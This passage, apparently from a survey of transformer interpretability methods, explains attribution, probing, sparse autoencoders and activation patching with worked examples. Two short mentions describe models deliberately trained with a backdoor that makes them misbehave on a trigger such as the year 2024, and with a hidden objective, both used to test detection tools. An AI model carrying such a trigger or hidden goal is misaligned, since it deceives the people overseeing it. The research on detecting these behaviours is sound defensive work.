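For example, a unit with a relevance of 2 and incoming contributions of 3 and −1 passes back 3 and −1, so the total stays at 2. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes this conservation from layer to layer as the principle behind the method. Relevance passes unchanged through a non-linear function that acts on one number at a time.

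Transformers cause two problems for this rule. First, when contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become huge. For example, contributions of 10 and −9.9 split a relevance of 1 into shares of 100 and −99. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* shows that the additions in the residual stream can produce such values even though the total stays the same. Second, an attention head multiplies its weights by its value vectors, and a rule based on gradient times input gives both factors full credit, just as it gave 6 and 6 for $x_1 x_2$.

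Early adaptations avoided some of these difficulties by omitting parts of the computation. Some passed no relevance through the MLP blocks. Another, TransformerLRP, treated the attention weights as constants, which removes any influence through queries and keys. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) passes relevance through the attention weights and divides it equally between multiplied factors. For the product $x_1 x_2$, this gives 3 and 3, the same as integrated gradients.

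*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes an efficient version of the method as the input times a modified gradient,

$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x z$$

where $z$ is the output and the tilde marks changed backward rules for non-linear functions, attention and normalisation. It needs only one backward pass.

LRP and AttnLRP return word scores if they continue down to the embeddings. *RelP* (2025) notes that the calculation can also stop at an intermediate layer, where it assigns shares of relevance to components. Voita and colleagues stopped it at a chosen encoder layer of their translation model to find each head's relevance. In the twin models, continuing to the words would give both models the same word scores, while stopping at the heads would assign all the relevance to head A in model 1 and split it equally in model 2.

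### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT runs the model on the input and on a reference input, then replaces each gradient with $\Delta y / \Delta x$, the difference in output divided by the difference in input. For the function that is flat above 1, moving from 0 to 2 changes the output by 1, so the ratio is 0.5 and $x$ gets the full credit of 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* presents this as a way to propagate information even where the gradient is zero. According to *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), DeepLIFT's main rule amounts to applying integrated gradients one layer at a time.

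Working layer by layer has a cost, because chaining these ratios does not always give the ratio for the whole network. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks that return the same output for every input:

$$f = \max\bigl(0,\ \max(0, x_1) - 1 - \max(0, x_2)\bigr)$$

$$g = \max\bigl(0,\ \max(0, x_1 - 1) - \max(0, x_2)\bigr)$$

At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, both return 1. With a baseline of zeros, the scores are:

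| | $x_1$ in $f$ | $x_2$ in $f$ | $x_1$ in $g$ | $x_2$ in $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |

LRP's scores also differ between the two networks. Word scores from DeepLIFT and LRP can therefore depend on a model's internal structure, which Sundararajan and colleagues consider a defect. This dependence does not help in studying heads, because a word's score does not show which component caused the difference.

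Like LRP, DeepLIFT can score hidden units as well as words. Shrikumar and colleagues found that it gave strong results on internal neurons and was faster than conductance, but lacked conductance's theoretical guarantees.

### Chefer's gradient-weighted attention

Chefer, Gur and Wolf combined relevance, gradients and attention rollout in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. Rollout gives the same scores whichever class one wants to explain. Their method is specific to a class, and its steps are:

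1. Choose a class and propagate relevance and gradients back from its logit to every head's attention map.
2. For each head, multiply the relevance of each attention weight by its gradient.
3. Set negative products to zero and average the rest over the heads in each layer.
4. Add the identity matrix for the residual stream, and multiply the resulting matrices across the layers.
5. Read off the row for the classification token, which has one score per input token.

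Steps 3 and 4 can be written as

$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \operatorname{mean}_h\bigl(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\bigr)^+, \qquad C = \bar A^{(1)} \bar A^{(2)} \cdots \bar A^{(B)}$$

where $b$ numbers the layers, $R^{(b)}$ is the relevance of the attention weights, and the plus sign means that only positive values remain.

The method uses every head but returns scores only for the input. Suppose the products for the attention from the classification token to "not" are 0.6 in head A and −0.4 in head B. The method sets the negative product to zero and averages the two, which gives 0.3. Two heads with products of 0.3 each would give the same result, so the final scores cannot show whether the positive contribution came from one head or several, or whether another head opposed it. Anyone studying the heads would have to save their separate values after step 2.

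A later version by Chefer and colleagues replaces the relevance with the attention weights. In *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) examined its use of positive gradients in image models. Keeping the negative gradients as well helped separate two objects in the same picture, but worked poorly on pictures with one object unless the calculation contrasted two classes. Using absolute values removed the distinction between classes. All of these versions average over the heads, so they score parts of the image.

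### Softmax redistribution and GIM

Gradients can also vanish inside an attention head, because its weights must add up to 1. Let $a_j$ be the head's score for position $j$ before the softmax, $s_j$ the resulting weight, and $g_j$ the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the gradient for the score as

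$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Suppose two positions have weights of 0.5 each and carry the same information, so that $g_1 = g_2$. The gradients with respect to both scores are then zero. Lowering one score doesn't change the output, because the weight moves to the other position, which carries the same information. Lowering both scores would change the output. Gradients therefore underestimate components in earlier layers that influence where a head attends through its queries and keys.

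Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair, because it resembles the way other components make up for a removed head. They found it in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. Their method, GIM (gradient interaction modifications), leaves the model's own predictions alone and changes the backward pass in three ways:

- It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which evens out the weights. At a temperature of 2, weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. Positions with different information then count for more, so the gradient no longer vanishes.
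- It treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant.
- It halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, which matches AttnLRP's equal division.

GIM scores words when applied to embeddings and connections between components when applied inside the model. The table gives word-score results on film reviews for two of the study's seven language models.

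| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Llama-3.1-8B: sufficiency (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5-1.5B: comprehensiveness | Qwen-2.5-1.5B: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| AttnLRP | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| GIM | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

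AttnLRP and GIM performed similarly, and both did far better than the older methods. Integrated gradients failed completely on comprehensiveness for the Qwen model, despite their mathematical guarantees. One of these, completeness, ensures that the scores have the right total, but not that they rank the words well.

On film reviews, the halving contributed more to GIM's results than the softmax correction did. In five models, leaving out the halving lowered comprehensiveness by 0.09 to 0.46, while leaving out the softmax correction lowered it by at most 0.05. Edin and colleagues expect improvements in word scores to carry over to components, but they measured the separate effects of the three corrections only on word scores.

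They did test the full method on components, using a benchmark in which each method ranks the connections between parts of a model. The evaluation then keeps only the top-ranked connections. On a measure of how well these preserve performance, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version based on integrated gradients and 0.93 for plain gradients. On a second measure, for which they ignored the signs of the scores, GIM did about as well as integrated gradients. Its advantage may therefore come from distinguishing helpful connections from harmful ones.

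GIM also assumes that a change to an earlier component always affects all the interacting attention scores together, an assumption Edin and colleagues call naive. When a change affects only one of the scores, the ordinary gradient is more accurate.

### Context-aware layer-wise integrated gradients

Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, apply integrated gradients at every layer of models such as BERT. They sum the scores across each token position's vector to get one signed score per position. They then multiply these scores by the gradients of the attention weights, average over the heads, and combine the layers as in rollout. The full method, CA-LIG, returns scores for input tokens, and a layered version keeps a separate set of token scores for each layer, but neither returns a score per head.

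For an image transformer, Mersha and Kalita added patches to a blurred picture in order of importance, or deleted them from the original, and recorded the model's confidence in its predicted class.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.448 | 0.437 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.473 | 0.346 |
| Chefer's method | 0.567 | 0.237 |
| CA-LIG | 0.617 | 0.215 |

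On film reviews, CA-LIG agreed better with human-marked words than the other methods did. This supports the plausibility of its explanations, but the only evidence of their faithfulness comes from images.

Mersha and Kalita also followed the sentence "This movie was absolutely amazing" through BERT's 12 layers. The scores were low in the first layers, reached a local peak at layer 8, dipped at layer 10 and were highest at layer 12, where they concentrated on "absolutely" and "amazing". They conclude that the last layers consolidate the decision. But this is one sentence, and they did not switch off any layer to see what it contributed. A score at layer 12 applies to the vector at a token position, which includes everything earlier layers added there.

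The layer-by-layer detail requires much more computation. With 12 layers and 50 points on each path, one explanation takes about 600 forward and backward passes, compared with 50 for ordinary integrated gradients.

### Why a gradient is not an intervention

A gate gradient estimates what would happen if someone removed a head, but it comes from a run in which the head was working normally. If a component has the activation $a$ and an experimenter would replace it with $r$, the estimate is

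$$F(a) - F(r) \approx (a - r)\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

This is exact only if the output changes at a constant rate from $a$ to $r$. Suppose a head writes 2 and the output equals that number up to a maximum of 1. The gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect of zero ablation is zero, while the real effect is 1. The estimate can also be too large, for example when a backup head starts working only after most of the first head's output is gone. A small change doesn't trigger the backup head, so the gradient estimate is larger than the drop in the model's output that removal causes.

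The integrated gradients method uses more points on the path, but it still has to divide joint effects among the components, and a component's share may differ from the effect of removing it alone.

The main advantage of gradients is speed, which matters most when there are many candidates. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which examines how language models make verbs agree with their subjects, scores every MLP neuron with relevance patching. This method, introduced in *RelP*, adapts LRP to attribution patching, which estimates the effects of activation patching from gradients. The paper treats the scores only as hypotheses about which neurons have a causal role. For the attention heads, which are far fewer, it directly measures how necessary and how sufficient each one is.

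## Reading what a layer contains: probes, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders

Ablation and gradients estimate how much a component matters to the output, but they don't show what information its activations contain. To make that information readable, probes translate activations into labels, the logit lens translates them into predicted words, and sparse autoencoders translate them into lists of features. Researchers mostly apply these methods to the residual stream after a chosen layer.

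### Training a linear probe

To test whether layer 6 of BERT contains each word's part of speech, a researcher would:

1. Run BERT on sentences in which people have labelled every word as a noun, a verb and so on.
2. Save the residual stream vector $h$ at each word's position after layer 6, leaving BERT's own weights unchanged.
3. Train a classifier, $p = \operatorname{softmax}(hW + b)$, to predict the label from the vector.
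4. Measure its accuracy on new sentences and compare this with always guessing the most common label.

With two labels, the probe amounts to a single direction, and its prediction depends on how far $h$ extends along that direction. Researchers have studied sentiment this way, for example.

High accuracy shows that the information is present in a form that a simple formula can extract. But the probe is not part of the model, and later components may not use that direction. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out from the ripples what word the letters spell, but the pond does not use that information. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

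For some purposes, it is enough to know that a layer contains certain information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that researchers had trained to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger, such as the year 2024. A linear detector built from pairs of answers unrelated to the trigger, such as "yes" and "no" to "Are you doing something dangerous?", separated triggered from normal inputs with an AUROC above 99% (50% is chance). A monitor like this can be useful even if nobody knows how the model produces the behaviour.

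### Control tasks

A probe with enough parameters can learn a task itself instead of extracting the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every distinct word a random part-of-speech tag, which stayed the same in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones.

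| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The more complex probe gained 0.1 points on the real task but was far better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the model, ELMo, a recurrent network that preceded BERT. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Accuracy alone can therefore favour a layer merely because individual words are easier to identify from it.

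*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on them. By that measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. Researchers still use control tasks, often adapted to rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning, so that position could not explain a probe's success. All 50 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B did better on the real labels.

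### Removing what the probe found

Control tasks test the probe, whereas removal experiments test whether the model needs the information. If $w$ is a probe's direction, the simplest removal is

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) repeats this step until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label. Each round trains a new probe and removes the directions it uses. BERT then predicts words from the altered vectors. As a control, the paper removes the same number of random directions. The table gives results for BERT's last layer, with the original words visible in the input.

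| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction, intact (%) | Property removed (%) | Random directions removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.34 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entities | 93.53 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |

A probe could identify phrase starts from BERT's representations 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information did not harm BERT's performance. BERT may have used the information in an earlier layer. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much performance fell when the property was removed.

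Repeated removal can destroy too much information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the experiment with 45 part-of-speech classes. The original method needed 765 projections in a space of only 768 dimensions. These cut word-prediction accuracy to 14.6%, but the same number of random projections cut it to 4.86%. A more precise method, mean projection, removes one direction per class, from the average vector of the other classes to the average vector of that class. This lowered accuracy from 94.12% to 65.39%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 93.85%. This is much better evidence that BERT uses parts of speech to predict words.

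Removing a single direction has the opposite problem, as Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe*. Suppose a layer stores the same fact $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can still recover $y$. The model's performance collapses if it uses the first copy and stays the same if it uses the second, even though the information is still available in both cases. In models trained to track how deeply brackets are nested, deleting the probe's direction reduced task accuracy by close to a third, while a newly trained probe did as well as before. When directions were removed until no linear probe worked, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy. Removing random directions reduced accuracy by less than 3%, so general damage cannot explain those losses.

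### The layer-by-layer picture of BERT

Probes produced an influential early account of what layers do. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained a series of probes for each of eight language tasks. The first had access only to the word embeddings, the next also to layer 1, and so on. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the improvement from adding layer $\ell$, the expected layer for a task is

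$$\bar E = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

For example, gains of 6, 4 and 2 points from layers 1, 2 and 3 give (6 + 8 + 6) / 12 ≈ 1.7.

Parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software ran separate programs for these tasks in roughly the same order. The order could differ for individual sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place, then as an organisation after identifying it as the thing being "smoked". Tenney and colleagues warned that finding a pattern with a probe doesn't show how the model uses it.

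Later work weakened this account. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, found that the order of tasks depends on how much text each example spans. At every span length they compared, grammatical relations had a lower expected layer than named entities, but the order reverses if the grammatical examples are long and the entity examples short. By varying the mix of lengths, they could obtain 196 different orderings of seven tasks. They reanalyzed probing data and did not intervene on BERT.

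Elazar and colleagues intervened by removing part-of-speech information from one layer at a time. When the words were visible, as in Tenney's study, removal did the most harm at layer 11 of 12, where it lowered word-prediction accuracy by 41 percentage points. When the word was hidden, removal did the most harm at layer 12 and around layer 3. In every pretrained model Jiang tested, probes worked best several layers after the layer where removing a direction did the most damage. The 2019 order is therefore better evidence of where information becomes easy to extract than of where BERT uses it.

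### The logit lens

A probe needs labelled data and a property chosen in advance. The logit lens needs neither, because it reuses the model's own unembedding matrix. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream after an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = \operatorname{LN}(h_\ell)\, W_U$$

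The result is the prediction the model would make if all later layers added nothing. In a 48-layer GPT-2, the predictions often changed from nonsense to words of roughly the right kind, and then to the final answer. After "GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers changed it to the correct "oregressive". When a passage repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the last few layers.

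The logit lens works because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, which encourages layers to represent information in similar ways but doesn't guarantee it. As *interpreting GPT* points out, a model could rotate its vectors between layers and compute the same answers, and the lens would then produce nonsense.

This problem is worst in early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that rare tokens dominate the lens's top predictions there, probably because most of the vocabulary is rare and the lens fails to decode the vectors. A tuned lens is meant to fix this by adding a small correction to each layer, trained so that the lens's predictions match the final output. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a model completes a "best of times" phrase with "worst". The ordinary lens shows relevant computation only in layers 9 to 11,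 while the tuned lens shows it six layers earlier.

Tuning the lens doesn't always help. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations. A tuned lens slightly reduced readability in four of six models, though it could only rescale the vectors, not rotate them, and a more flexible lens might have done better. Some of the vectors work even though the lens cannot decode them, so information can evidently affect the output without resembling a word prediction. Conversely, *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10.

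### Direct logit attribution

The lens gives one reading for the whole stream, so it cannot separate the heads within a layer, as direct logit attribution does. If component $c$ adds the vector $o_c$ at the final position, its contribution to the positive-minus-negative score is

$$\text{contribution}_c = \frac{o_c \cdot (w_{\text{pos}} - w_{\text{neg}})}{\sigma}$$

where $w_{\text{pos}}$ and $w_{\text{neg}}$ are the columns of $W_U$ for the two labels, and $\sigma$ is the divisor that the final normalisation used in the actual run. (Any other linear steps in the normalisation can go into the $w$ vectors.) *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which uses a similar calculation for whole layers, notes that it is exact only if each label is a single token.

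Suppose that the toy model's residual stream has two numbers, that $w_{\text{pos}} - w_{\text{neg}} = (1, -0.5)$, and that the normalisation divides by the root mean square of the final vector. For "not good", the components might write:

| Source | Vector added | Product with (1, −0.5) | Contribution (divided by 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Head A | (−2.5, 1.0) | −3.0 | −1.5 |
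| Head B | (0.5, −0.6) | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| MLP block | (−0.6, 1.2) | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Total | (−2.0, 2.0) | −3.0 | −1.5 |

These are the contributions from the earlier example. Head A and the MLP block push the score towards "negative", and head B pushes it the other way.

Removing head B barely changes the score, which goes from −1.5 to −1.49. The final vector becomes (−2.5, 2.6), and its root mean square rises from 2 to about 2.55, so the score is −3.8 / 2.55 = −1.49. If the divisor had stayed at 2, the score would have fallen to the expected −1.9.

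The logit lens has a related problem, because it recalculates the divisor at each layer. In this example it gives 0.78 after the embedding, −1.58 after the heads and −1.5 after the MLP block. So the MLP block seems to make the prediction slightly less negative, although its direct contribution is −0.6.

Effects that pass through later components cause a larger error. If the MLP block writes its vector only because head A detected a negation, removing head A removes both vectors. The remaining (1.1, −0.2) gives a score of about +1.5, a change of 3.0, twice head A's direct contribution. A head in an early layer could have a direct contribution of zero and still control the answer by supplying information to later heads.

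### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and the logit lens both limit in advance what a researcher can find, to a chosen property or to words in the vocabulary. It would be simpler to read the individual numbers in an activation, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of feature values $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

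$$z = \operatorname{ReLU}(h W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = z W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second, the sparsity penalty, pushes most feature values to zero. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature's direction. Developers usually fix its length at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking all the feature values and lengthening the directions. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) used an SAE with about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. On average, 41 of these features were active at a time.

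The features come without labels, so researchers or a language model look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that one doctor might label a feature for chest pain and raised troponin "myocardial infarction" while another might label it "unstable angina".

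An SAE covers only the part of the model it was trained on. This is most often the residual stream, but it can also be an MLP block's output or the combined outputs of a layer's heads. Barez and colleagues describe attention outputs as the least studied of these. Each location needs its own SAE, and Metzger and colleagues estimate that training one typically takes 500 to 3,000 GPU hours.

### Tracing a feature back to the heads

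A feature is a direction in an activation, not a head or a layer. Several heads can write to the same feature, and one head can write to many features. A feature in the residual stream at layer 12 may come mostly from components in layer 3.

Because the stream is a sum, one can split a feature's input among the components in the same way as a logit. If $e_i$ is the encoder's column for feature $i$, then

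$$h \cdot e_i = \text{embedding} \cdot e_i + \sum_c o_c \cdot e_i$$

where the sum covers every head and MLP block up to that point. Suppose a feature for negated praise in the toy model has $e_i = (-0.8, 0.6)$. The embedding supplies −0.24, head A 2.6, head B −0.76 and the MLP block 1.2, a total of 2.8. Head A is therefore the main direct source. With an SAE trained on the heads' outputs joined end to end, the encoder's weights divide into one block per head, which gives a similar breakdown within that layer.

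Like direct logit attribution, this calculation can miss indirect effects, since part of the MLP block's 1.2 may depend on head A. Measuring head A's full effect on the feature requires switching the head off and seeing how the feature's value changes. Testing whether the feature affects the answer requires a separate experiment that changes the feature itself.

### Evidence for and against sparse autoencoders

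SAEs have helped people find things they did not know to look for. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective and challenged several teams to identify it. One team quickly found it by examining SAE features that were active when the model showed potentially concerning behaviour, then finding training examples that activated the same features. SAE features also tend to be active in more consistent contexts than individual neurons are.

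But the rebuilt activation is never exact, and the explanation omits whatever $\hat h$ is missing. Part of the error comes from the sparsity penalty. If an activation consists of one feature with a true value of 2, training minimises $(2 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which gives $z = 2 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the SAE returns 1.8, and it sets any feature with a true value below 0.2 to zero. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage, for example by keeping only the $k$ largest values without penalising their size. However, Barez and colleagues report that better reconstruction at the same sparsity does not reliably improve results in practical tests. A more direct check is to replace $h$ with $\hat h$ in the model and measure how much the model's predictions worsen.

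SAE features can also be misleading. In a poorly tuned SAE, 10% to 50% of features may almost never activate. A specific feature can absorb part of a general one. For example, a feature for words starting with "s" may stay off for "short" because a "short" feature activates instead, so someone using the general feature as a detector would miss that word. SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can find substantially different features, so a feature may partly reflect the training run.

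For these reasons, a plain probe is often the better tool when the concept is already known. Barez and colleagues recommend probes and other supervised methods for that purpose, and SAEs for exploring what a model represents. A probe for a patient's race, for example, needs records labelled by race, while an SAE might reveal such a feature without anyone looking for it. Li and colleagues found that SAE features active in the same documents, such as those for mathematics and code, also tend to point in similar directions, so groups of features may be as meaningful as individual ones.

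## Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching tests whether a component's activation causes the model to answer two inputs differently. It runs the model on one input, replaces the component's activation with the one from the other input, and measures how much the answer changes.

### The procedure

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compare several versions of the method. In the most common one, a researcher would:

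1. Choose two prompts of equal length that differ in one respect and have different answers. The clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (Mary), and the corrupted prompt the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end (John).
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every component's activation.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, here "Mary" minus "John".
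4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but give one component its stored clean activation. All later components recompute their outputs.
5. Record the new logit difference, then repeat step 4 for the next component.

The normalised effect is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

If the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 1.0 in the patched run, the effect is (1.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.5, so patching the component closes half the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value.

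When the two runs barely differ, the denominator is close to zero, so a trivial change looks large. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeated its analysis without prompt pairs whose logit differences were less than 0.10 apart.

The formula is also easy to misapply. Bahador (2025), in *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning*, patched a GPT-2 model trained on epilepsy research and reported that two layers recovered 56% and 13.6% of the preference for the right answer. Applying the formula to Bahador's logit differences gives 70% and 86%. Bahador also concluded that definitions are localised in the final output layer because patching it gave 100% recovery. But no computation follows that layer, so patching it reproduces the clean answer regardless of where the model stores its knowledge.

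### What the two prompts have in common

Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates those that handle the language. Components that only detect that the sentence is about a place do the same thing in both English prompts, so patching between those prompts doesn't find them. Ablation disrupts all of this information at once, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda usually prefer patching.

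Even within one task, the results depend on which words are changed. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name mover heads, which copy the answer to the end of the sentence, when they changed only the second "John" in sentences like the one above. Almost every version of the method found all three when they changed the two names in the first clause instead.

### Adding noise or swapping a word

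A researcher can corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words instead of writing a second prompt. Meng and colleagues did this in 2022 and concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle MLP blocks. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with 145 pairs of factual prompts. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while swapping one landmark for another produced only a weak one. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on the settings.

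Noise seems to disrupt the model beyond removing the relevant fact. In clean sentences about Mary and John, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Swapping a name redirected this attention to the other name, but noise split it between the two, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that steer the name movers brought the normalised logit difference back to 1.04 after a swap but only to 0.49 after noise. Noise also made head 0.10 appear harmful, although other evidence suggests it helps.

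Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words instead of adding noise wherever possible. They don't conclude that noise always exaggerates the peak, because swaps gave a sharper one on some arithmetic tasks.

### Probability or logit difference

The same change in a logit can change a probability by very different amounts. Raising one logit by 2 and leaving the others alone raises a probability from 0.2% to about 1.5%, but from 27% to about 73%. A head that always adds the same amount to a logit can therefore look negligible in one run and decisive in another.

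Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. After Zhang and Nanda swapped a name, the original answer had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. With this measure, they missed head 11.10, which opposes the right name. When they replaced all the names, the probability fell to 0.0005 and they missed both main opposing heads. They found both heads when they measured the logit difference instead.

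The logit difference can also mislead. The corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that answer's logit and look like a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately and comparing several measures.

### Layers and positions

Meng and colleagues patched several neighbouring MLP blocks together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching each block individually and adding up the effects. Joint patching gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. Several blocks may have an effect together that none has alone, so a peak plotted at layer 16 describes the whole window. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

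Patching a component at every token position shows whether it matters anywhere, while patching one position at a time shows where the information is. Abdelsalam and colleagues patched the residual stream one position at a time in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their prompts were short Python programs in which, for example, a function's name mentioned odd numbers while its code tested for even ones. Patching had its strongest effect at the changed word around layer 2, at a few intermediate tokens around layers 10 and 11, and at the last token around layers 23 to 26.

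The median effect was about 1.0 at both the changed word and the last token, and 0.52 at the tokens in between. Patching the whole residual stream traced information through the model, but it cannot identify the heads that moved that information.

### Enough or needed

The procedure above, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, patches clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether a component is enough to restore the answer. The reverse, noising, patches corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary for that answer.

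Suppose the right answer depends on two heads, A and B. Both heads must have clean activations in an AND arrangement, while at least one must in an OR arrangement.

| Arrangement | Clean A patched into corrupted run | Corrupted A patched into clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | No change, because B is still corrupted | Answer lost |
| A OR B | Answer restored | No change, because B is still clean |

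Denoising misses both heads in the AND arrangement, and noising misses both in the OR arrangement, which resembles a head with a backup. In the AND arrangement, head A may carry essential information that has no effect without head B. An unchanged output after denoising therefore doesn't imply that the relevant information was elsewhere, although *PatchLens* interprets it that way.

Even a component that is enough to restore the answer may depend on others. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation already reflects what the head copied. Noising shows that the model also needs the head.

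### Path patching

Patching a head changes the input of every later component, so it gives the head's total effect without showing the route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that head A adds 1.0 to the logit difference directly and another 2.0 by changing where head B attends. Putting A's corrupted output into a clean run lowers the logit difference by 3.0. To find out how much of this passes through B, Wang and colleagues used the following steps:

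1. Run the model on the original sentence and on one with different names, and store the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again with A's output from the other sentence, holding every other head at its original output. Record the query that B would now have.
3. Run the original sentence once more, giving B the recorded query and letting everything after B recompute.
4. Compare the logit difference with its original value.

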